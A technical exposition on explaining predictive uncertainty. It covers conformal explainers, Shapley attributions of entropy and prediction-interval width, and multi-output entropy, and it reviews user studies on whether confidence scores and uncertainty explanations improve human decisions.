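Conformal prediction can give explanations a guarantee if the aim is to describe the model rather than the world. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, look for a region of an image that is enough for a network to make the same prediction as it does for the whole image. They start from any heatmap:

1. For each held-out image, they keep the pixels with the highest attributions and set the others to a fixed baseline value. They find the highest cut-off at which the network still predicts the same class.
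2. They choose a common cut-off that about 95% of the held-out images reach. With 1,000 images, about 950 have an individual cut-off at least that high.
3. For a new image, they keep every pixel with an attribution above the common cut-off.

If the new image is exchangeable with the held-out ones, there is about a 95% chance that the region includes the pixels that were enough for that image's prediction. The network then usually predicts the same class from the region alone, but not always, because the region may also include extra pixels that could change the prediction. Alkhatib and Lowry found that the observed agreement was closer to the chosen level when they kept or removed whole patches of similar pixels than when they treated each pixel separately.

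A smaller region indicates a better heatmap. With a random heatmap, it may take almost the whole image to preserve the prediction. In tests with five explanation methods on six image datasets, FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate SHAP values quickly, generally gave the smallest regions, and Kernel SHAP gave much larger ones.

None of these steps uses the true class of an image. If the network classifies a husky in the snow as a wolf, the method could return a patch of snow, and the guarantee would still hold because the network also classifies the patch alone as a wolf. A 95% region is therefore not evidence that the prediction has a 95% chance of being right.

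Alkhatib and Lowry also mention earlier methods that use conformal prediction to put an interval around each attribution score. These methods need held-out cases with known correct scores, which can be hard to get for images but are feasible to compute for small tables. For example, the agency could use a fast approximation of SHAP and compute the exact values for 99 held-out houses. If the approximation for floor area was within 4 of the exact share for 90 of them, an estimate of 55 for a new house would get an interval of 51 to 59. This interval has a 90% guarantee of containing the exact share because the agency can compute that share for every held-out house.

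## Can the uncertainty itself be attributed to features?

Ordinary SHAP divides a prediction among the features, but the Shapley formula works with any value function. If v(S) measures the uncertainty about a house's price when we know only the features in S, averaging over the orders in which features can be added gives each feature a share of that uncertainty. People can sometimes act on these shares. For example, if most of the uncertainty comes from the house's age because old houses vary so much in condition, the buyer can pay for a survey.

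### Entropy in place of the prediction

Watson and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many outcomes are plausible and low when one outcome is nearly certain. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. If a model predicts a 50% chance that a house will sell within a month, the entropy of that prediction is 0.69 nats. At 90% the entropy is 0.33, and at 99% it is 0.06.

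For a price, a density replaces the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. If the price follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ln σ + 1.42. The mean price doesn't appear in the formula. For houses that the agency's model values at 350, the price entropy is 4.60 in the first town, where σ is 24, and 5.51 in the second, where σ is 60. The entropy of a continuous outcome depends on the unit and can even be negative, so only differences are meaningful. An increase of 0.69 nats doubles the standard deviation and hence the width of the interval.

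Watson and colleagues use the expected local entropy as the value function in their experiments. They calculate v(S) as in ordinary SHAP, but average the entropies of the altered cases instead of the model's predictions for them.

In their example with two features, where X sets the mean of the outcome and Z its standard deviation, ordinary SHAP gave Z a share of zero. The average of ln Z is −1 when Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected entropy with no features known is −1 + 1.42 = 0.42. Learning X leaves it at 0.42. Learning that Z equals z changes it to ln z + 1.42, whether or not we know X. The shares are therefore

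- X: 0
- Z: ln z + 1

Z's share is −1.30 nats at z = 0.1 and +0.89 nats at z = 0.9. A feature's share is negative when it makes the case less uncertain than the average case and positive when it makes it more uncertain. The shares differ by 2.20 nats, so the prediction interval is nine times as wide at z = 0.9 as at z = 0.1 (e^2.20 ≈ 9).

Because the shares compare a case with the average, they don't show how large the uncertainty is. In the second town, where every price has a standard deviation of 60, all the shares would be zero, as in the first town.

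Watson and colleagues also describe a different entropy game, in which v(S) is the entropy of the outcome when only the features in S are known. It does not average the model's output. Suppose prices across the first town follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 72, and knowing floor area and age reduces this to 24. The shares then add up to ln(24/72) = −1.10 nats, because the features together cut the standard deviation to a third. Under the expected local entropy, the shares would be zero. So a user has to decide whether to ask how much a feature helps to predict the price or why this house is harder to value than others.

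For the game that starts from no knowledge, Watson and colleagues prove that a feature adds nothing in every case if and only if the outcome is independent of it, given the other known features. The expected local entropy lacks this property, because X gets zero even though the outcome depends on it. Watson and colleagues still used it in their experiments. Koenen and colleagues explain that the alternative needs the full distribution of the outcome for every possible set of known features, which usually can't be obtained.

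### Dividing the loss of a single prediction

LossSHAP, an older, related method, divides the model's loss on a case with a known outcome among the features. With a logarithmic loss, v(S) is −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the true outcome from only the features in S.

Take the house with a 90% chance of selling within a month, against an average of 60%. Suppose the probability is 80% when the model knows only the asking price and 70% when it knows only the season. The shares of the loss depend on what happens next:

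| Outcome | Share of asking price | Share of season | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells within a month | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| Does not sell | +0.90 | +0.49 | +1.39 |

If the house sells, both features reduced the loss. If it doesn't, both increased it, and the asking price accounted for most of the increase. Nobody knows which row applies until the month is over, so LossSHAP is a tool for examining past predictions. It can do this very well. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applied it to a hospital model that predicts durations, after deliberately swapping the labels of two operating rooms in the incoming data. The model's overall loss showed no visible change, but a plot of the share attributed to one of the rooms showed a sharp change. The same kind of plot revealed a temporary data corruption at a hospital that nobody had noticed.

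When labels are unavailable, the loss that LossSHAP explains can be replaced by its average under the model's own probabilities, which is the entropy. For the house at 90%, the loss is 0.11 if it sells and 2.30 if it doesn't, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.33. Watson and colleagues see it as an advantage that entropy needs no labels, for instance in online advertising, where an advertisement shown today may lead to a purchase a week later but a change in the data needs quick attention. The drawback is that entropy uses the model's probabilities in place of actual outcomes, even when those probabilities are wrong. In the second town, where only 70% of the houses with this score sell within a month, the average loss is 0.76, but the entropy is still 0.33.

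### Noise or lack of knowledge

An attribution of total entropy doesn't show whether better data would help. To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, Watson and colleagues use an ensemble, a set of models that make separate predictions for the same case. The members can be the trees of a random forest, or repeated runs of one neural network with different parts switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). The split takes three steps:

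1. Average the members' probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
2. Compute each member's own entropy and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
3. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. What remains is the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between the members.

If two members both give a house a 50% chance, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50% and the total still 0.69, but each member has an entropy of only 0.20, so 0.49 is epistemic. The Shapley formula can divide the total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty among the features. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have challenged this additive split, but keep it because it is widely used.

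### What the entropy experiments found

The clearest test used the simulated data with ten features, where ordinary SHAP had missed the five that affect only the variance. Watson and colleagues trained a second model to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors, then computed SHAP values for the second model. These values were large for the variance features and clustered around zero for the five mean features. The method works here because the second model was trained on actual errors, which can be calculated only when outcomes are known.

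They then deleted values from the data at random, to imitate incomplete records, and checked how well the attributions still ranked relevant features above irrelevant ones. With half the values missing, the AUROC was 0.68, only somewhat better than guessing.

In tests on four small medical and sensor datasets, adding a little noise to one feature of the test data gave that feature large attributions, some positive and some negative, even though its values rarely left the range of the training data. Such attributions could help an agency find which input has changed when its valuations suddenly become less certain.

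Other examples rely on visual inspection. For handwritten digits that people often confuse, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty, and the odd angle of an 8 increased it. In a film review, the uncertainty came partly from a sentence in which the reviewer denied that the film was great cinema but admitted to enjoying it. These attributions are plausible, but nobody knows the correct ones. With only two classes, the uncertainty attributions were closely related to the ordinary ones, as expected, because a single probability determines the total entropy.

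Watson and colleagues also offer a test of whether a feature's attributions concentrate around zero. Suppose the agency computes age's share of the uncertainty for each of 99 held-out houses and sorts the results. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the range from the 5th smallest to the 95th smallest has a 90% chance of containing age's share for a new house. The agency doesn't need the sale prices of the 99 houses.

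In the simulation, these ranges contained between 89.5% and 90.4% of new attributions, against a target of 90%. In the variance model, the range for one variance feature ran from −0.48 to 1.03, and the range for one mean feature ran from −0.04 to 0.06. The ranges for all ten features included zero, so a user has to judge whether a range is narrow enough to ignore the feature. A narrow range is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative. The guarantee also covers only the numbers that this estimator would give for another house. If the estimator is wrong about age, it will probably be wrong in the same way for the new house, and the range will still contain the result.

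### Dividing the width of a prediction interval

Most users see uncertainty expressed as an interval rather than an entropy. In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025) divide the width of a conformal prediction interval among the features. For each set of features, they train a new model on only those features, calibrate it on held-out cases, and record the width of its interval for the case being explained.

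Suppose the agency's 90% interval has a width of 200 with no features, 110 with floor area alone, 190 with age alone, and 80 with both. Floor area narrows the interval by 90 if it comes first and by 110 if it comes second, so its average share is −100. Age narrows it by 10 or by 30, so its average share is −20. The shares add up to −120, the change in width from 200 to 80.

Retraining can divide even the plain conformal interval, which has the same width for every house. But every house then gets the same −100 and −20, which describe the model as a whole and can't explain why one house is harder to value than another. To explain that, the agency needs a conformal method whose interval width varies, such as conformalized quantile regression. The attribution method can also divide the upper or lower end of the interval, which may matter more than the width to someone planning for a river's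 highest likely level.

The Shapley value splits the joint effect of two features equally. Il Idrissi and colleagues also use the proportional Shapley value, which splits it in proportion to each feature's effect alone. Here floor area alone narrows the interval by 90 and age alone by 10, and their joint effect narrows it by a further 20. The equal split gives each feature 10 of that 20, while the proportional split gives 18 to floor area and 2 to age, for total shares of −108 and −12. Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest comparing the two results and being more careful when they rank the features differently. On a dataset of Facebook posts, the rankings depended on both the splitting rule and whether the quantile model was linear or a forest.

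In a simulation with five features that set the mean, five that set the spread, and one that had no effect, the attributions of interval width fell between those of the mean and those of the variance. This happens because a model retrained without a feature that predicts the mean makes larger errors and needs a wider interval, so the feature gets credit for narrowing it. In the example with X and Z, X would therefore get a share of the width, although it gets nothing under the expected local entropy. On concrete strength data, the width attributions ranked the features differently from SHAP.

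The main drawback is the number of models required, which is 256 for eight features and 65,536 for 16. Il Idrissi and colleagues reduce this number by sampling the orders in which features are added, which gives estimates that are correct on average. With 1,000 orders of 16 features, the calculation was about ten times as fast. On a dataset with 238 features, they used only 50 orders, which can still require up to 11,900 models. The usual coverage guarantee applies to each interval used in the calculation, but not to the features' shares, which have no observable true value to cover.

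### Tracing the width to past cases

The width of a conformal interval comes from errors on held-out cases, so another way to explain it is to find out which of those cases are responsible. ConformaDecompose, the method by which Yapicioglu and colleagues recalibrate an interval on increasingly similar cases, does this in four steps:

1. It groups the held-out cases by their features, their predictions and an estimate of how unstable the model is for each of them. For a random forest, this estimate is the disagreement between the trees.
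2. It orders the groups by their distance from the new case.
3. Starting with the most distant group, it reduces the weight of that group's errors almost to zero and recomputes the interval.
4. It keeps the change if the interval doesn't widen, and moves on to the next group.

Yapicioglu and colleagues illustrate this with a seven-year-old car advertised for about $40,300. The interval was initially $4,855 wide, based on about 73,000 listings in four groups, and then narrowed by 6.4% to $4,545. The group that had widened it most consisted of very old cars with an average price of about $8,000. A dealer could conclude that the interval for this car shouldn't depend on errors for those older cars, and that most of the width has some other cause.

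The share of the width that counts as reducible depends heavily on the number of groups. For the car data, it was 2.7% with two groups, 6.4% with four, 23.2% with six and 18.8% with eight. The method also keeps only the changes that don't widen the interval, which favours intervals that are too narrow. Coverage fell on all four of the other datasets, against a target of 90%. For the age of an abalone, the average interval shrank from 6.7 to 5.7 rings and coverage fell from 91% to 85%. On the other three, coverage fell by about two percentage points, to 87%, so some of the "reducible" width was evidently necessary. Yapicioglu and colleagues claim no coverage guarantee for the narrower intervals and recommend them only for diagnosis.

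They report that the reduction correlates strongly with the instability estimate, often above 0.9, as evidence that the reduction reflects epistemic uncertainty. I would discount this because the method multiplies every interval by that same estimate, which makes a correlation likely. The estimate cancels out in the percentage reduction, where the correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.90.

### Several outcomes at once

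Some models predict several related outcomes, such as the number of bicycles that people will rent in each part of a day. The uncertainty about the whole day then depends on how the outcomes move together, so Koenen and colleagues define three levels of entropy:

- the entropy of each outcome by itself
- the entropy of each outcome once the earlier ones are known
- the joint entropy of all the outcomes

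They prove that a feature's share of the joint entropy equals the sum of its shares at the middle level. Subtracting the joint share from the sum of the feature's shares for the separate outcomes gives its effect on the dependence between the outcomes.

Suppose a landlord is selling two flats, each with a standard deviation of 24 around its predicted price. If the two errors are unrelated, the joint entropy is the sum of the separate entropies. If the flats are in the same building and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the joint entropy is 0.51 nats lower, because knowing the price of one flat makes the other much easier to predict. The interval for each flat stays the same, so a method that explains the flats separately would attribute none of this reduction to the shared building. Lower joint entropy does not always mean less financial risk, though. The standard deviation of the landlord's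 total revenue rises from 34 to 46, because a lower-than-predicted price for one flat now tends to come with a lower-than-predicted price for the other.

Koenen and colleagues confirmed the blind spot in a simulation with four outcomes. When they explained each outcome separately, a feature that controlled only the correlation between outcomes received an attribution of exactly zero. At the middle level, the same feature had the largest attribution toward lower uncertainty.

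In the bike-rental data, the features that drove the daily uncertainty differed from those that drove the prediction. On one weekend, the temperature at 6 am lowered the joint uncertainty about the day and strongly increased the dependence between its two-hour blocks. The same feature can also drive both the prediction and its uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) examined a network that corrects gyroscope readings, and the same gyroscope axis had the largest attribution for both the correction and its estimated variance.

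Koenen and colleagues also compared two electricity-use forecasters that were nearly equally accurate. Dependence between the hours accounted for a much larger part of the attributions for Chronos, a large pretrained model, than for DeepAR, a smaller network trained on the data. But they had to estimate the entropies from simulated forecasts, and two estimation methods gave substantially different results for Chronos. The difference between the forecasters was clear with either method, but its size remained uncertain.

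### What happens when the uncertainty estimate is wrong

In the calculation with X and Z, we knew the true standard deviation. In practice a model has to estimate it, and the Shapley formula divides whatever estimate it receives. The table shows the share of Z under four estimates:

| Estimated standard deviation | Share at Z = 0.1 | Share at Z = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Z (correct) | −1.30 | +0.89 |
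| Half of Z | −1.30 | +0.89 |
| 0.5 for every case | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − Z | +0.89 | −1.30 |

All the shares add up exactly, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem. In the last row, the least predictable cases appear to be the most predictable. The second row may be more dangerous, because its shares are correct but its intervals are half as wide as they should be, so a nominal 95% interval would contain only 67% of outcomes.

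Epistemic uncertainty has the same problem. A classifier gave the converted warehouse, which is 500 square metres larger than the average flat, a quick-sale probability above 99.9%. Suppose an ensemble has one member that adds 0.015 to the log-odds per square metre and another that adds 0.025. If the warehouse's other features are average, both members give it a probability above 99.9%, so they barely disagree and the epistemic part is close to zero. Dividing that part among the features would not show that the training data contain no comparable building.

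Some explanations of uncertainty only restate how it was estimated. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* estimates uncertainty from how badly a system reconstructs each feature of a patient's record, and presents those reconstruction errors as the explanation. A second version discounts the errors according to the features' attributions for the prediction. This approach takes little computation and matches the estimate exactly. It can identify an unusual blood pressure, but the reconstruction errors don't show when patients with ordinary records have very different outcomes.

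More computation doesn't necessarily reduce the error. Koenen and colleagues estimated entropies by fitting a bell curve to simulated forecasts that had heavier tails. The error grew with more simulations because the estimate converged on the wrong value. Errors that were the same for every set of known features partly cancelled out in the attributions, as in the second row of the table, but errors that varied between sets remained.

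Before using uncertainty attributions, an agency should therefore check the uncertainty estimates against actual sales, separately for each kind of house whose predictions it intends to explain.

### Comparing methods of uncertainty attribution

Researchers have tested these methods in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Schiller and colleagues propose a common framework and try it on a wine quality dataset with 11 features and on images of handwritten digits. The methods they compare use a procedure from Bley and colleagues, which runs an ordinary attribution method on every member of an ensemble and takes the variance of a feature's shares across the ensemble as its uncertainty attribution.

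This recipe uses the uncertainty in each feature's attribution to attribute the prediction's uncertainty to the features. It works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the attribution method has no randomness of its own. Correlated features are another difficulty. For the house with two records of its floor area, model A gave the agent's record 50 and the registry's record 0, and model B did the opposite. In an ensemble of these two models, each record's share has a variance of 625, although both models predict the same price. The covariance between the shares cancels their variances in the prediction, but the recipe as Schiller and colleagues use it leaves the covariance out.

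Their framework covers five properties. Correctness means that uncertainty falls when the highest-ranked features are replaced (feature flipping). Consistency means that reruns agree, continuity means that similar inputs get similar explanations, and compactness means that a few features get most of the attribution. The fifth property, conveyance, is their own addition and means that uncertainty from a known source shows up in the attributions of the right features.

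Two metrics measure conveyance. Rank improvement is the change in a feature's uncertainty rank, divided by its original rank, when that feature is moved to four standard deviations above its training average. A feature that rises from 8th to 2nd scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75, and one that falls from 3rd to 9th scores (3 − 9)/3 = −2. Conveyance similarity compares the attributions with a formula for how the network's random switching should spread to each feature if the effects are roughly linear.

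The table gives results for the wine data with Monte Carlo dropout. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Measure | Better if | Integrated gradients | SHAP (sampled) | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between reruns (rank correlation) | higher | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Feature flipping | lower | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
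| Change for similar inputs | lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rank improvement | higher | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance similarity (rank correlation) | higher | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because their random sampling adds variance unrelated to the ensemble, and the results on most measures matched this expectation. But SHAP had the best score for continuity, and feature flipping barely distinguished the methods, so someone who relied on either measure alone could have chosen a method whose rankings were almost random from run to run. These results are evidence against sampled SHAP in this recipe, but the study didn't test the entropy-based Shapley values of Watson and colleagues.

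The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated across cases. Schiller and colleagues argue that they capture different things, since one checks a prior belief about which feature should cause uncertainty and the other checks the network's mechanics. They may be right, but users still have no single answer to whether a method conveys uncertainty. On the digits, rank improvement was negative for every method, and the study couldn't establish whether the attributions were poor or the altered images were unsuitable.

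Feature flipping can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, which adds new uncertainty when the test is meant to remove existing uncertainty. Its rankings of the methods were fairly consistent from case to case on the wine data, with an average correlation of 0.85, but much less so on the digits, where the correlation was 0.26.

The results also depended on how the ensemble was built. When Schiller and colleagues switched off random connections instead of whole neurons, one gradient-based method's conveyance similarity on the digits (measured by the cosine) rose from 0.08 to 0.99. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because they could feasibly switch off connections only in the last layer. They present the experiments, which used 100 test cases from each of five splits per dataset, as an illustration of the framework. None of the eight metrics compares the estimated uncertainty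 with the model's actual errors, so an ensemble that was confident in its wrong predictions about the wines could still get good scores.

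## Do people make better decisions when they see uncertainty with an explanation?

A prediction interval of 310 to 390 beside the attributions helps a house buyer only if she uses it well. Researchers distinguish between following a model's advice, which they call reliance, and being willing to follow it, which they call trust and usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is appropriate if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Trust is calibrated if it matches how trustworthy the model is.

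Relying less on a model does not automatically lead to better decisions. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 houses will sell within a month, and is right about 80 of them. An estate agent who always follows it makes 80 correct decisions. If warnings about uncertainty lead her to overrule 30 predictions roughly at random, about 24 of those predictions would have been right, and her total falls to about 62. If the 30 include 18 of the model's 20 mistakes, her total rises to 86. She follows the model 70 times in both cases, so an experiment has to record which predictions people follow, not just how many.

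### Reading too much into a bar chart

People might take attributions alone as a sign that a prediction is reliable. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other information that explanations leave out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predict disease risk. One was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, similar in style to LIME and SHAP charts.

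For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the bar chart, for example, they had to judge whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars show how much each feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk.

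Participants correctly judged 68% of the statements about what the bar chart contained. Only about 20% recognized what it left out (a figure calculated from the coefficients of the published regression), below the 33% expected from random guessing. Those who got this wrong were more confident in their answers than those who got it right. Counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would alter the prediction, were harder to understand (53% correct) but less misleading, since 39% of participants recognized what was missing from them.

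"Cannot infer" was always the right answer to the questions about missing information, and some people may have been reluctant to choose it. All the questions were about the influence of features, not whether the prediction was correct. The experiment therefore did not test whether people would treat a tidy attribution as evidence of accuracy, though it makes this plausible.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such mistakes arise by interviewing nine people about explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP values. Participants generally understood what an explanation contained. When they needed information it did not contain, they often answered from an assumption about how the explanation worked, without noticing that the information was missing. More explanations, on a dashboard or from an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these assumptions.

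The researchers then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation can't answer a question and offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions. A similar approach for the house would be to print the interval next to a note that the shares do not indicate how far the sale price may be from 350.

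### Confidence scores beside SHAP values

A confidence score is meant to indicate reliability, so it might improve decisions even if attributions do not, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and others on predicting people's incomes. Participants trusted the AI more when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that the scores made their final predictions more accurate. In a 2023 experiment by Chen and others, also on incomes, feature-based explanations tended to increase reliance on wrong predictions.

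Cau and Spano ran their own experiment with 288 people, who decided whether to accept or reject loan applications and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI. The other five saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four of these five groups also saw an explanation, and in one of the four it was a set of SHAP values. Everyone practised on eight loans with feedback before deciding on eight more without it.

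High confidence made people much more likely to agree with the AI, raising the log-odds of agreement by 1.22. Someone who agreed with half of the low-confidence predictions would therefore agree with about 77% of the high-confidence ones. Participants also found loans with high-confidence predictions easier to judge.

But this reliance was not appropriate for the loans in the experiment. Cau and Spano had deliberately included more mistakes than usual, and the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence loans, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Someone who followed every high-confidence prediction and overruled every low-confidence one would have made three correct decisions out of eight, compared with five for someone who always followed the AI. Participants were more accurate on the high-confidence loans, but with only four loans at each level, those loans may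 just have been easier.

SHAP values did not significantly improve accuracy. The estimated effect was positive, at 0.34 in log-odds, but its p-value of 0.035 was above the 0.01 threshold that Cau and Spano set because they tested several hypotheses. A modest benefit is still possible. The effect of high confidence on reliance also did not differ significantly between the types of explanation.

Cau and Spano also asked participants what had mattered most to their decisions. Those who saw explanations ranked the loan details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. But the AI's confidence clearly affected their decisions, so asking people what they used is a poor substitute for observing what they decide.

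No group saw SHAP values without a confidence score, so the experiment can't show which of the two is more useful alone. It also can't show how a well-calibrated score would affect decisions. The scores came from an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 80 did not mean that 80% of such predictions were right.

### Trusting the model that reports fewer doubts

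People may also prefer a model that appears certain, whether or not it is more accurate. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 196 responses from people who imagined choosing a system to recognize handwritten digits. All of them rated two models from their accuracy figures. The first scored 99% on one set of images but only 80% on a validation set, and the second scored 95% and 90%. Participants trusted the second model more, which was sensible because the first model's large drop suggested that it had memorized its data. The average ratings differed by 0.70 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

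One hundred participants then compared two more models using maps of the whole dataset, with a few example images beside them. The maps marked which images each model was uncertain about or could easily get wrong after a small manipulation. Participants placed more trust in the model with fewer uncertain images (d = 0.52).

Newen and colleagues count this as successful trust calibration. But they gave participants the same accuracy figures for both models, and a model that marks more points as uncertain may just be flagging more of its mistakes. A better check is whether the images marked as uncertain are hard to read. Of the 85 people who explained their choice, 29 said they relied on this check and 36 on the number of uncertain points.

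The maps did not make people more satisfied with the explanation than the accuracy figures alone did (d = 0.17, p = 0.25), or increase their stated trust in it (d = 0.07). Newen and colleagues describe the maps as significantly more mistrusted, but the p-value was 0.070, above their threshold of 0.05. Nobody in the study had to accept or reject a prediction, so it did not measure decision accuracy.

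### Showing or suppressing the uncertainty of an attribution

The estate agent could also print an interval around each share, such as 57.5 ± 9.8 for floor area. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested whether such intervals help when the uncertainty comes from measurement error in the inputs. They analysed data from 131 online workers who accepted or rejected wines. A system estimated each wine's quality from five chemical measurements and divided the score among those measurements.

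One version showed ordinary attributions. Another added the uncertainty of each attribution, so a reader could see how much an error in the alcohol measurement might change alcohol's share. A third version suppressed the uncertainty by penalizing LIME's regression for giving weight to badly measured features. In one example, this reduced alcohol's share from +2.5 to +1.3 and moved some of the credit to other features. Participants could still compare the new shares with the original ones. (There was also a version that combined suppression with visible uncertainty, and one without attributions.)

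Each participant used two of the versions, with 15 wines for each:

| | Ordinary attributions | Uncertainty shown | Uncertainty suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per wine | 15.3 | 18.3 | no significant change |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Trust (1 = slightly agree, 2 = agree) | 1.35 | no significant change | 1.92 |
| Participant's uncertainty, relative to the system's | 1.21 | no significant change | 0.97 |

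Showing the uncertainty made people about 20% slower without significantly changing their accuracy or trust. Suppressing it increased trust and came with 1.3 more correct decisions. That gain is tentative, because Wang and colleagues had not included the number of correct decisions in their preregistered analysis plan. The plan measured accuracy by how close people's estimates came to the wine's actual quality score, and on that measure suppression was not significantly better than ordinary attributions.

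Suppression also made participants more certain about their own estimates, although the alcohol measurement was no more precise. This did no harm because Wang and colleagues had chosen wines for which the system worked well. They did not test whether people's trust was appropriate. With wines that the system misjudged, the same increase in trust might have led to more wrong decisions.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest why visible uncertainty may not help. Some imagined the worst case and lowered their estimates, while another used the best case to justify accepting a borderline wine. One participant believed that a low level of vinegar taint should improve a wine, but the system gave that low level a share of −0.1. She correctly understood the range when she saw that the share had an uncertainty of 1.0, but she used it to confirm her belief and added a point to her estimate.

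In this experiment, people's estimates were closer to the wines' actual quality scores with any of the versions that included attributions than with the one that did not. But the system was good at judging these wines, so anything that encouraged people to follow it would probably have improved their estimates.

### Explaining the verdict or explaining the doubt

An explanation of why a model is uncertain might help more than another number. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested this in fact-checking with 208 online participants. A language model judged whether eight claims were true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents each verdict was based on. For each claim, they chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

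One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of the uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty percentage. The uncertainty explanations came from a method introduced in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025). The method uses the language model's attention to find linked passages in the claim and the documents, and labels each pair as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. The model then writes an explanation of how the most important pairs affect its certainty.

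The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict (p = 0.164):

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well, with a gap of 37 to 39 percentage points between the rows. According to the published test statistic, the type of explanation accounted for less than 2% of the variation between participants. Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. The seven-point difference in the use of wrong verdicts, for example, could be chance or a real benefit of explaining uncertainty.

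Participants rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, with effects of about half a standard deviation, but stated trust did not differ between the groups. The paper reports a positive correlation of 0.43 between trust and reliance over all participants, but negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results can't both be right because the groups had similar average levels of trust and reliance, so one of the signs is probably wrong.

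The groups may have performed so similarly because participants could check the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. People without an explanation seem to have made up for it by checking the evidence. A house buyer usually can't do this, because no document contains the future sale price.

The explanations of uncertainty may also have been too inaccurate to help. Sun and colleagues tested their method by adding random words to the input, recording how much each word changed the model's uncertainty, and checking whether the explanations mentioned the words that changed it most. With the language model and type of claims that Warren and colleagues later used, the correlation was at most 0.10, which is very weak, though better than the −0.08 from ordinary prompting. People preferred these explanations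 to those from ordinary prompting when rating qualities such as helpfulness and logical consistency, but they did not use them to make decisions.

The certainty percentages did not indicate accuracy either, because the experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The percentages were also easy to misread, because they were calculated from the entropy of the model's output and were not the probability that a verdict was right. One verdict of "false" had a certainty of 31%, which sounds as if the claim was probably true.

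This experiment and the one on loans therefore show that people respond to confidence scores, but they don't show whether good scores improve decisions. Testing that would require scores that are calibrated for the cases people see, and a comparison group that doesn't see the scores.

### Five experts and nine blood cells

Doctors might make better use of an uncertainty explanation, since they can compare it with their own knowledge. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The explanation attributes about half of the uncertainty to his smoking. An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, which is a useful finding because they can ask him.

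These explanations consist of the reconstruction errors from the previous section, weighted by each feature's importance to the prediction. A large error suggests the case is unlike the training data.

The researchers tested these explanations with five medical experts, who looked at nine images of blood cells. Three predictions were right and had low uncertainty scores, three were wrong with high scores, and three were wrong with low scores. For each image, the experts saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw the uncertainty explanation and reported whether it had raised, lowered or not changed their confidence.

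Before they saw the explanations, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The paper concludes that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of those 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts a reason to agree. Without separate figures for high and low scores, we can't tell whether the experts ignored warnings. The study also didn't include anyone who saw the predictions without scores, so the scores may have prevented some mistakes.

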